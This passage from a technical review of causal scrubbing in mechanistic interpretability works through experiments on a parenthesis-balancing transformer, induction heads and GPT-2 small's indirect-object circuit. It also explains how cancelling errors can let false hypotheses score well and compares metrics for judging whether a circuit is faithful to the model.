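$$1 - \frac{2d(1-d)}{1/2} = (1-2d)^2$$

The wrong claim's score is the square of the correlation between A and B. It is 88% if the features disagree on 3% of inputs and 98% if they disagree on 0.5%. The numbers would differ for log loss.

In practice, two features can even agree on every input. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, studied transformers on a bracket task of this type. The rules "the counts are equal" and "the brackets nest properly" both fit the training data perfectly, and different models followed different rules. On that data, a claim that a component detects equal counts permits the same swaps as a claim that it detects nesting.

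One remedy is to add inputs on which the candidate features differ, but such inputs can be rare in a random dataset. In the parentheses study, few strings passed the combined test but failed the horizon test. Wang and Murfet found that the training examples that best separated their two rules were almost nested or almost equal in their counts. They also found that changing the mix of training data shifted how many models learned each rule. They wanted to control what models learn, but these near misses would also make good test inputs.

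Inspecting attention patterns is not a safe substitute for causal scrubbing, because a pattern can correctly predict which rule a model follows while pointing to the wrong component. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined parenthesis classifiers on unseen strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but improper nesting. Models with heads whose attention tracked the positions where nesting breaks were more likely to follow the nesting rule, even when those heads didn't implement it.

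The researchers also recommend a check that needs no new data. It involves running the test twice, once with a particular component's original input and once with a swapped one, while everything else stays the same. The examples on which the swap raises the loss most show which swaps are harmful. In 1a, this check could have pointed to the swaps into heads 1.0 and 2.0.

### Experiments 2a and 2b: what heads 1.0 and 2.0 read

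The first two experiments did not establish how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the result of the combined test. Under 2a, they depend only on position 1, where they use head 0.0's output, which reflects the proportion of open parentheses in the whole string, and the embedding, which shows whether the first parenthesis is open.

For each of the two heads, the algorithm first draws a string that matches the reference on the combined test. It then takes head 0.0's output from a second string that matches the first on the combined test, and the embedding from a third string that only has to match the first on whether it starts with `(`. If the reference is `(())`, head 0.0's output might come from `()()()` and the embedding from `((((`, which fails the equal-count test. The two heads' other inputs come from random strings.

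The score fell from 93% to 88%, which the researchers took as evidence that the claim was a reasonable approximation. In a control, they took head 0.0's output from a completely random string, and the score was still 84%. The difference between 88% and 84% was statistically significant, so the head matters. But only four of the 88 points depend on giving it a matching input, so 88% is weak evidence for the claim about head 0.0. The claim accounts for less than half of the gap between the control's 84% and the 93% from 1b.

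A likely reason for the control's high score is that about three quarters of the references are unbalanced. Head 2.1 still gets a matching input in the control, so it can flag many of the unbalanced references without using heads 1.0 and 2.0.

Experiment 2b adds a claim about how head 0.0 encodes the proportion. If the head attends equally to every parenthesis from position $i$ onwards, a share $p_i$ of its attention goes to open ones. Let $h_o$ be what it writes for an open parenthesis and $h_c$ what it writes for a closed one. Its output is then

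$$p_i h_o + (1 - p_i) h_c = \frac{h_o + h_c}{2} + (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_o - h_c}{2}$$

The first term on the right is constant. The second, $\phi(p_i)$, moves along a single direction as the proportion changes. The researchers found that $h_o$ and $h_c$ barely depend on position and point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995, so $\phi$ should capture nearly all of the output.

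To test this, they split the output into $\phi(p)$ and an error term and declared the error unimportant. $\phi(p)$ still had to come from a string with the same combined-test result. The loss was 0.53, almost the same as in 2a, so the model doesn't seem to need the error term. This supports the claim about the encoding but adds no support for the claim that head 0.0 computes the right proportions, because a mistake there would already have raised the loss in 2a.

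### Experiments 3a and 3b: one bad input among forty

Experiment 3a returns to 1b and makes its claim about head 2.1 more specific. If the head only collects horizon results from each position, we should be able to replace its input at one position independently of its input at the others. The algorithm therefore draws a separate string for each position, with the same horizon result at that position as the string it replaces. The new string must also be long enough to have a parenthesis at that position.

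The researchers replaced head 2.1's input at one position at a time and looked for patterns in the strings that produced a high loss. They found that the input at the end marker carries some information about the last parenthesis, so they allowed swaps between end markers only when the last parentheses matched. Adding this condition lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

Even so, the score was only 77%. The loss on balanced references was 3.61, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss of 0.97. Head 2.1 signals "unbalanced" if it finds a failure at any position, so for a balanced reference, up to 40 independent draws must all show no sign of imbalance. If each draw has a 1% chance of showing a false sign, at least one of 40 draws will show one 33% of the time. At 2% this rises to 55%, and at 5% to 87%. A small inaccuracy in the horizon feature can therefore raise the loss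 on most balanced examples.

Some of the inaccuracy came from head 0.0, which also pays some attention to positions before the current one. To allow for this, the researchers defined an adjusted proportion at position $i$:

$$p_{\text{adj},i} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1 - b)\,p_i$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the proportion of open parentheses before position $i$, and $b$ is the share of attention that goes to them. The estimate of $b$ for each position and string length comes from the head's attention pattern.

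For example, the string `((((()` reads `()` from position 5 onwards, so $p_5$ is 0.5 and the horizon test passes there. But the four earlier parentheses are all open, so if $b$ were 0.2, the adjusted proportion would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which looks like a failure. The algorithm may insert this string's activation at position 5 of a balanced reference under 3a, but not under 3b.

The final classification is still correct with the adjusted test. In a string with equal counts, the overall proportion is 0.5, which is a weighted average of the proportions before and after the split. The adjusted proportion averages the same two numbers but gives the earlier part less weight, so it exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p_i$ does. In a string with unequal counts, the adjusted and original tests can disagree, but this doesn't change the classification because the string already fails the equal-count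 test.

With the adjusted proportion, the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.68 and the score rose to 84%, with the improvement on balanced references. The same correction made no significant difference in 1b, where the loss went from 0.30 to 0.33. The error noticeably increased the loss only when head 2.1's input came from 40 strings instead of one.

### Experiment 4: all the claims together

The last experiment combines 2b and 3b and scores 72%. Redwood Research had expected scores to fall as the claims became more specific and the replacements accumulated over several layers. The combined experiment tests more of the mechanism than 1b does, so it exposes small errors that 1b misses. Its lower score therefore doesn't mean that the detailed hypothesis is a worse account of the model than 1b.

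The researchers noted that the final loss of 1.22 is roughly the sum of the losses in 2b and 3b, 0.53 and 0.68. Both experiments build on 1b, so that sum counts its loss of 0.30 twice. If the errors simply added up, the final loss would be 0.30 from 1b plus the extra 0.23 from 2b and 0.38 from 3b, or 0.91. The remaining 0.31 suggests that the errors make each other worse, perhaps because each head normally limits the damage when another gives a wrong signal.

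The researchers had some evidence for a mechanism that their explanation may have missed, in which head 1.1 detects certain horizon failures and copies this information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. This would explain why head 2.0 rejected about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test. Experiments 2a, 2b and 4 all treat this path as unimportant, so they resample the activations along it.

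They also thought that a closer description of head 0.0's uneven attention might help predict strings that fool the model, but they didn't pursue this. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) made a similar prediction about a language model that has to close nested lists with the right number of brackets. The model measures nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over the whole context, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the depth look too small. When the researchers tested this, the model closed nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists also fooled ordinary transformers of similar ability.

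## Worked example: induction heads and indirect objects in language models

Researchers at Redwood Research also used causal scrubbing to test two explanations of how language models predict text: the standard account of induction heads and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Earlier ablation experiments had supported both, but the explanations scored much lower under causal scrubbing, which restricts where each head gets its information as well as which heads take part.

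### The two-head account of induction

Induction means predicting B after "A B … A". Suppose the name Dursley appears twice in a text, and the model splits it into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", the model should predict "ley", because "ley" followed "urs" the first time.

Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit of two heads in different layers that does this:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. At the first "ley", it records that the token before was "urs".
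2. At the second "urs", the induction head forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key at the first "ley", which contains the record from step 1, so the head attends there.
3. The value at that position contains the token "ley". The induction head copies it to the output, which raises the probability of "ley".

Under this hypothesis, the induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head.

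### The model, the text and the scale

Redwood's model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. The researchers used its attention patterns to pick out heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head.

They measured the loss only where induction tends to be useful. For each token A, they compared two simple ways of predicting the next token in web text. One used bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows A in general. The other adjusted those statistics to the current text. If A has already appeared there $m$ times followed by B and $n$ times followed by something else, the adjusted probability of B is

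$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta(m - n)\right)$$

where $p$ is the bigram probability, $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the current text. If $p$ is 1%, $\beta$ is 2 and B has followed A both times so far, the probability rises to 36%. The researchers kept A if the adjusted prediction had a lower average loss than the bigram prediction by at least a small margin.

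The test set consists of predictions where the last token of the context is on this list. The researchers didn't check whether induction gives the right answer in a particular text, so they didn't select for texts where it does. Scores were lower when they measured the loss on all tokens.

The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on the test set. The researchers then paired each text with a random other text and ran heads 1.5 and 1.6 on the random text and the rest of the model on the original, which raised the loss to 0.213. They set 0% at 0.213 and 100% at 0.160, so the percentages measure how much of the two heads' contribution a hypothesis preserves. These percentages can't be compared with those in the parentheses study, which set 0% at the loss with shuffled labels. If shuffled labels gave a loss of 1.16 here, resampling both induction heads completely would score 95% on that scale instead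 of 0%.

A loss of 0.160 is surprisingly low for such a small model, since it corresponds to a typical probability of 85% for the correct token. The loss may be this low because the average counts the excluded tokens as zeros, which would shrink every loss by the same factor and leave the percentages unchanged.

Most of the hypotheses in the study are only that some paths are unimportant. They don't sort inputs by a feature, so each test amounts to a resampling ablation with one replacement text.

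### Testing the three claims separately and together

To test the claim about values, the researchers computed the induction heads' values using the layer-0 attention output from the other text and only the token embeddings from the real one. This recovered 90% of the loss, while the same test on the queries recovered only 51%.

The claim about keys needed a stricter test. Using head 0.0 as the only real input would show that the induction heads rely on it, but not that it works as a previous-token head. The researchers therefore took its attention weights from the other text and let it read only the preceding token from the real text. This recovered 79%.

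With all three restrictions applied together, the score was 35%. The separate tests are more lenient because each one leaves the other two inputs intact. An induction head needs all three inputs because the query and key together determine where it attends, and the value determines what it copies from there. If bad queries leave only half of the benefit, bad keys reduce that half further.

The product 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79 is 36%, which is close to the joint score. For every later hypothesis in the study, the product is within about one percentage point of the joint score. But this is a pattern in one set of results, not a rule of causal scrubbing.

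A tester needs both the separate scores and the joint score. The separate scores show that the queries are the weakest part of the account, which can't be seen from the joint score. But only the joint test checks the whole hypothesis, and the separate scores average 73%, which makes the account look twice as good as it is.

The low joint score concerns how Redwood's trained model gets its low loss, not whether a previous-token head and an induction head can perform induction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this pair as sufficient for induction in the two-layer model. But in Redwood's model, most of the induction heads' contribution depended on information that the simple account leaves out. When Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of the people who proposed this account and asked them to guess the score, the guesses were roughly right.

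### Raising the score from 35% to 89%

The researchers then refined the hypothesis five times. The table gives the loss recovered for each of the three parts alone, the product of those three values, and the loss recovered for all three parts together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Product | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| 1: all layer-0 heads, with attention from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
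| 2: the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
| 3: four layer-0 heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| 4: three of those heads read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| 5: head 0.0 has typical and atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 88% | 89% |

Many layer-0 heads attend partly to the current position. They add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream, and the induction heads can learn to use this copy along with the original. **Hypothesis 1** therefore lets every layer-0 head pass on information about only one token, which is the current token for queries and values and the preceding token for keys. The attention weights still come from the other text, so the result can't depend on where these heads attend in the real text. The joint score rose to 62%, and the values needed no further work.

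**Hypothesis 2.** The next refinement lets queries and keys use the current token and the two before it. The induction heads can then respond more strongly when several tokens match, as in the Dursley example, where "D" and "urs" both come before "ley" each time. Three tokens was the smallest window that captured nearly all of the effect, and the joint score rose to 76%. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) later found a related specialisation, with some induction heads responding to long matching passages and others to short ones.

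**Hypothesis 3.** Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent head 0.1, often attend to every copy of the current token. In this model, position affects where a head attends but not the values it reads, so a layer-0 head gets the same output from any copy as from the current position. Scrubbing replaces the attention weights with weights from another text, which don't line up with the copies in this one. If the current position gets an average weight of 0.3, the scrubbed head may pass on only about 30% of the usual signal, while the intact head passes on all of it.

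The researchers responded by leaving these three heads and head 0.0 intact when computing queries and keys. This gave the highest joint score in the study, 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific. The four heads could now pass on any information from the text, so the hypothesis no longer explained what information the induction heads get from them.

**Hypothesis 4.** To recover some of that specificity, the researchers split the output of each self-attending head into two terms. The first is what the head would produce if every position attended only to itself, and the second is the error. They kept the first term and took the error from the other text. The queries still scored 97%, which is good evidence that these heads only supply information about the current token. For the keys, they returned to hypothesis 2, which restricts head 0.0 again. The joint score was 86%.

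*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that in larger language models, with about a billion parameters, a head that only detects duplicate tokens was necessary for induction, although a standard screen for induction heads never flagged it.

**Hypothesis 5.** The keys were now the weakest part of the explanation, because head 0.0 doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the model splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". Head 0.0 also behaves unusually around several types of quotation mark, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a full stop. The researchers called all these positions atypical and the rest typical. The test could then replace the head's attention pattern at a position only with a pattern from another position of the same type. This is the study's only use of a feature to match replacements.

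The rule is crude and partly wrong, because it groups together cases where the head does different things. But it raised the score for the keys from 91% to 94% and the joint score from 86% to 89%. The final hypothesis came within two points of hypothesis 3 and makes much stronger claims about where the information comes from, though choosing by score alone would have favoured the vaguer hypothesis 3.

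Researchers disagree about how far these refinements count against the original account. One of the researchers who first described induction heads replied in a forum discussion that they had always expected such heads to match several tokens, and had presented the simple circuit as the minimal way to build one. The researcher also acknowledged that a software bug had led them to misunderstand the heads in their own two-layer model. The reply is a fair defence of the general idea, but a tester still has to specify which tokens and heads matter, and the minimal circuit gives the wrong answer for this model.

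### A stricter measure of the same account

The percentages above compare average losses, so an improvement on one prediction can offset damage to another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* by using a score based on the absolute change in loss on each token. They studied a model with the same architecture and the same three key heads. Their method, path patching, is a simpler form of causal scrubbing that tests which paths matter but does not test claims about features.

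On this measure, the naive account explained 64% of the effect for values, 49% for queries and 53% for keys. All three together explained 28%, more than the 17% expected from multiplying the three separate figures. Including all layer-0 heads at the relevant token raised the joint figure to 49%, and a three-token window raised it to 55%. These results should be lower than Redwood's earlier ones partly because they cover all tokens, not just those where induction is useful.

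Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues traced part of the remaining gap to a second behaviour in head 1.5, rather than to missing detail about induction. The head also seems to copy words that are generally likely to recur, such as names, whether or not the preceding tokens match. Their three-token hypothesis explained 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on uncommon tokens that had already appeared in the text. When they added paths that let head 1.5 detect the word it was about to copy, the joint figure on all tokens rose to 73.5%.

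### Induction circuits in larger models

Research on much larger models also places most of the complexity in the queries and keys. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound. It then copies what is there, as a literal induction head does. This fits Redwood's results, where the simple claim about values scored 90% from the start and the claim about queries only 51%.

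The matching can also use several criteria at once. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave the same model a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary". The heads that found "Sue" matched the current "Mary" with a record that "Mary" had come just before "Sue", as the standard account predicts. Separately, they matched information about names of aunts and uncles at both positions. The researchers found further interactions and considered even an account with these two matches a dramatic oversimplification. A hypothesis with only one query feature and one key feature would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

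Larger models can also spread induction over more heads, which affects the choice of baseline. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed heads from Pythia 410M, an open language model with 384 heads, and measured its accuracy on an induction task. Accuracy was only 3.7% with every head intact, and it fell to 0.85% with three heads removed, 0.10% with eight removed, and zero with the 11 heads most selective for induction removed. If a tester set the 0% baseline by resampling only some of the induction heads, the others would still perform the task, and the scale would cover only part of the behaviour.

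### Scrubbing the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. His hypothesis specified which token position each head works at and which heads feed its queries, keys and values. In each run, the original sentence supplied the paths in the circuit, and a second sentence from the same template, with a random subject and indirect object, supplied everything else.

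The first version allowed information to pass through any MLP layer on the way from one head to another. This matches the paper's claims, because Wang and colleagues had studied only the attention heads. They knew that removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. In this version, the scrubbed model had an average logit difference of 1.85, which was 50% of the original.

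The second version was stricter inside the circuit, where heads had to pass information to each other directly, without an MLP in between. It was more lenient about inputs that the circuit doesn't explain, such as the queries of the S-inhibition heads, which could use any head or MLP in the earlier layers. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

Results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test and 64 in the second. With about 100 sentences, the averages are accurate to within about six points, so the two tests do differ. But if the results follow a roughly normal distribution, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name a higher probability on about 19% of sentences in the first test and 37% in the second. The intact model does so on 0.7%.

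Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Before any scrubbing, the standard deviation of its logit difference is about 30% of the average. Variengien suspected that different names activate different structures inside the network. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem with mean ablation. Scores for the middle half of their sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on particular sentences.

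### Why the score fell from 87% to 50%

One of the two reasons Variengien gave for the gap is that resampling lowers the model's performance on this task more than mean ablation does. Miller and colleagues later confirmed this for whole heads.

The other difference is that causal scrubbing tests paths, while the original test kept or removed whole heads. According to the circuit, the induction heads influence the name mover heads only through the S-inhibition heads. In the mean-ablation test, the name movers could also receive the induction heads' correct output directly, because both groups were in the circuit. Causal scrubbing prevents this by giving the name movers the induction heads' output from the other sentence.

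Later evidence complicates the second reason. Miller and colleagues also closed such shortcuts, by ablating every connection outside the circuit instead of every head, and the score went up. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, which means that the excluded connections had on balance been reducing the model's preference for the right name. They didn't test complete paths, which they thought would take too much computation in general, but their result shows that restricting the connections between heads doesn't always lower the score.

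The replacement sentences may explain part of the difference. Variengien used sentences with their own subject and indirect object, which could push the model towards a different answer. Miller and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names and no correct answer.

Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than it had seemed from the 87%, but that the new results weren't low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. On this view, the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the model's performance, but many other paths also matter, and nobody has a concise way to describe them. This is a reasonable interpretation of the 50% result. The 22% result is weaker evidence against the paper, because it comes from testing a claim about direct connections that the paper never made.

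Although the circuit is incomplete, it helped Wang and colleagues find inputs that fool GPT-2 small. The circuit works by detecting which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object. For example, they put a remark that Mary had a good day before the clause in which John gives Mary something. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a control where the extra sentence repeated the subject instead. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

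## Wrong explanations that pass because errors cancel

Nobody knows the full mechanism of GPT-2 small, so there is no correct answer for judging the indirect-object circuit's score of 50%. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (March 2023) by building small computational graphs by hand. They knew what each graph computed, so they could test whether causal scrubbing distinguished true hypotheses about it from false ones.

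### Where the test worked

Their first graph adds four random digits from left to right. Given 4, 9, 6 and 1, it computes 13, then 19, then 20. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph could have added the digits, and resampled 10,000 times for each. The true order had a mean squared error of 0, and shuffled labels gave 68.2. Between these extremes, the error rose as the hypotheses got more steps wrong.

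Suppose the hypothesis is that the graph starts by adding the first and third digits. For 4, 9, 6 and 1, those digits add up to 10, so the test may take the first subtotal from 7, 0, 3 and 5, whose first and third digits also add up to 10. But the graph actually starts by adding the first two digits, so the subtotal changes from 4 + 9 = 13 to 7 + 0 = 7. Its answer drops from 20 to 14, a squared error of 36. A hypothesis that only reverses the first two digits causes no such error, because 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 are equal.

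Another experiment confirmed that the test can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same result within a single node, such as quicksort and mergesort. The graph checks whether 1/a is less than 1/b, while the hypothesis has a single node that checks whether a is greater than b. On digits from 1 to 9 the two checks always agree, and the scrubbed error was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. With other data they can disagree. For example, if a is −1 and b is 2, only the first check succeeds.

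Scheurer and colleagues then found a more serious problem, which they called cancellation. Some hypotheses do not match the graph even on the test data but still pass, because the swaps improve some predictions and harm others by the same total amount.

### A sum that is always 2 too high

In the clearest case, each input has three random digits followed by either 1 or −1, with equal chance. The label is the sum of all four numbers. The graph computes the sum and adds 2, so its absolute error is 2 on every input. The false hypothesis is that the graph ignores the last number, which allows the test to replace that number at random:

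| Last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the swap lowers the answer by 2 and happens to correct the offset. In the second, it raises the answer by 2 and doubles the error. The average error after scrubbing is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as before. Shuffled labels gave an error of 6.0, so the loss recovered is (6.0 − 2.0)/(6.0 − 2.0), or 100%.

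The exact match depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the average loss would rise from 4 to 6, because an error of 4 counts as 16. That would only barely reveal a mistake, since the shuffled baseline would be 55.5 and the false hypothesis would still score 96%.

### A score of zero divided by zero

The study's other example is less convincing. The inputs are the four pairs of bits, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ. The graph returns the first bit, so it is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11. The hypothesis is that the graph returns the second bit. The test therefore keeps the second bit and randomises the first, so the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

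The graph's error is 0.5, the scrubbed error is 0.5 (0.51 in the experiment, because of sampling), and the shuffled error is also 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues report this as 100% loss recovered, but the formula gives

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.5}{0.5 - 0.5} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. The graph does no better than chance, so there is no performance for a hypothesis to explain. The example does show that the average can stay the same while the individual errors change completely. The lesson for a tester is to check that the intact model clearly beats the baseline before calculating a percentage.

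### Cancellation in the three-number example

An ordinary small mistake can have the same effect as the contrived-looking offset in the sum. In the earlier case from Redwood Research's three-number example, node A checks whether the first number is above 4, but the tester mistakenly thinks the threshold is 3. Suppose the label is now true when the first or second number is above 3, so that the network itself makes mistakes.

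| Triples | Number out of 1,000 | Network's error rate | Scrubbed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number is 4, second is 3 or less | 40 | 100% | 4.8% |
| All others with a true label | 800 | 0% | 4.8% |
| False label | 160 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 4% | 4% |

The network wrongly outputs false on 40 triples. Scrubbing one of these usually sets A to a number above 4, which corrects the answer. Scrubbing one of the other 800 triples with a true label sometimes sets A to 4, which makes the answer wrong. Each of these 840 triples has a 1 in 21 chance of an error after scrubbing, so the expected number of errors is 840/21 = 40, the same as before. The false claim about A therefore recovers exactly 100%, measured against the 29.6% error rate for shuffled labels.

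The same network and hypothesis scored 76% when the labels were the network's own outputs. Only the labels changed, so the score depends on the labels as well as on the explanation.

The errors cancel exactly because the OR in the hypothesis always equals the correct label. The vague hypothesis that a classifier's output represents the correct label will score 100% for any classifier, even one that is right only 60% of the time. The test swaps outputs only between inputs with the same label, so each output still occurs with each label as often as before.

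### How much an imperfect model can hide

Cancellation needs predictions that can improve. Let $\ell$ be the intact model's loss on an input and $\ell'$ its loss after scrubbing. The change in the average splits into harm and benefit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell'] - \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\max(\ell' - \ell, 0)]}_{\text{harm}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\max(\ell - \ell', 0)]}_{\text{benefit}}$$

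If the loss can't go below zero, the benefit can't exceed the model's average loss. A score of 100% can therefore hide harm up to that amount. In the three-number example, the harm under the false hypothesis is 3.8 percentage points, just below the limit of 4.

This gives a quick check on published scores. The parentheses checker has a loss of 0.0003 on a scale that runs to 4.30, so cancellation can't have raised any of its scores by as much as 0.01 of a percentage point. The induction study's scores could be inflated far more. Its model has a loss of 0.160, but scores of 0% and 100% are only 0.053 apart in loss, so the limit on hidden harm is three times the length of the scale.

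That limit is generous for a language model, because part of its loss comes from uncertainty that no model could remove. Suppose the model already gives every possible next token $y$ its true probability $p(y)$, and the scrubbed model gives it $q(y)$ instead. If the swaps don't depend on which token actually comes next, the expected rise in log loss is

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is never negative. An ideal predictor can therefore have a high loss and still have no errors that could cancel. The danger comes from errors that the model could have avoided given its input, such as a constant offset or a wrong threshold.

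### Measuring changes before averaging

Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at individual examples instead of the average, and noted that Redwood's researchers had started to do so. A commenter suggested a single number that does much the same, the expected absolute change in loss, $\mathbb{E}|\ell' - \ell|$, which counts a decrease in loss against the hypothesis just as it does an increase. This number is 1.0 for the sum with an offset, 0.5 for XOR and 7.6 percentage points for the three-number example, whereas the change in the average is zero in all three.

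Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose path patching scores use this measure, also recommend fixing one input, resampling many times, and averaging the signed change. Sorting the inputs by that average can show what the hypothesis got wrong. In the three-number example, every improvement would be on a triple that starts with 4.

Testers should compare the losses directly rather than calculate a percentage for each example. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that when the model's own effect on an example is close to zero, dividing by it can produce an extreme score even if the circuit has no major defect. For instance, if the effect is 0.01 before an intervention and 0.05 after it, the score is 500%, although the effect changed by only 0.04. Using differences avoids this problem. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness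 this way, as the gap between the model's score and the circuit's on each example, averaged over all examples.

Even the loss on a single example can hide a change. If the graph in the sum example added 1 instead of 2, replacing a final 1 with −1 would move the answer from 1 too high to 1 too low without changing the absolute error. Another commenter therefore proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones, using KL divergence for probabilities. For a network that outputs plain numbers, the tester can keep the usual loss function and use the original outputs as labels.

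Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would be an improvement, but thought errors could still cancel because the measure is an average. The commenter had the better argument, because KL divergence is never negative, so a change on one input can't offset a change on another.

An explanation can match a network's outputs and still contain errors that cancel within a single run. One of the method's developers gave the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation that includes only the first term reproduces every output but misses the other two terms, which cancel.

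### Should an explanation have to reproduce noise?

Shlegeris defended measuring average performance in the comments on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*. Researchers sometimes want to explain the average itself, for example why a model does well on a validation set and whether it will do well on new data. Comparing outputs also penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce random interference, or a heuristic that fires on some inputs without affecting average performance. When Redwood's researchers published the method, they similarly argued that matching the full pattern of outputs would require explaining even the behaviour of a network with random weights.

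In the two-feature neuron from Redwood's work on superposition, resampling the interference term leaves the average squared error unchanged. But the original and resampled terms are independent, so the squared distance between the outputs they produce averages $8p^2q^2$, twice what the interference adds to the loss. A correct explanation of the neuron would therefore pass a test that compares average loss but appear flawed in one that compares outputs.

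The commenter replied that if the interference changes the outputs, a hypothesis that leaves it out is incomplete. A leftover memorised circuit might add harmless noise on one dataset and ruin performance on another. This is a strong reply to Shlegeris's example, because someone who wants to predict performance on new data can't assume the noise will stay harmless. In the two-feature neuron, the interference averages out only because the features are independent with mean zero. On data where both are usually active and positive, it would push predictions in the same direction.

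The right measure depends on the claim. Average loss is the right test of the claim that the last number makes no difference to this graph's average error on this dataset, which is true. But the graph does not ignore the last number, and a tester needs individual losses or outputs to find that out. The difference would matter as soon as someone removed the offset, because the repaired graph would make no errors but the scrubbed version would have an average error of 1.

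Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, balanced by prompts that ask which is smaller. A component that favours common words helps on one version and hurts on the other. If the measure is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, the component's contribution averages to zero, and the parts that store facts about animals stand out. Taking absolute values before averaging would count the word-frequency component as important. The researcher designed this dataset to cancel a known effect, whereas the cancellation in the sum with an offset was unintended.

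### Do real circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether circuits give the same answers as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues kept 95.6% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

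Those percentages imply that many errors cancel out. The model made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. The circuit would correct about 750 of them and add roughly 500 of its own, so it would be slightly more accurate than the model but share only about a fifth of its own errors with it. Resampling ablation raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced to 40.6%, but agreement on the prompts the model got right fell to 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both figures, since the gap between them can shrink simply because the circuit has become worse at the task.

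These errors were at least partly systematic. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce them, and found a set of 63 additions, each a head at a particular token position. On new prompts, the additions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Similar random additions reached at most 41.3%. The object in the sentence often caused the errors. When they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit again gave the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

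Some of the disagreement arises simply because models tend to make errors where two answers have nearly equal scores, so a small disturbance can change the result. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers whose scores were equally close, several gaps on other tasks narrowed, but gaps remained for every indirect-object circuit in their main comparison.

Comparing outputs can also reveal where a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL divergence between model and circuit on a million pairs of original and replacement inputs for each of three tasks. For the indirect-object circuit, the average was 5.15 and the worst pair reached 14.64, more than five standard deviations above the average. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so parts of the model outside the circuit may respond to romantic objects.

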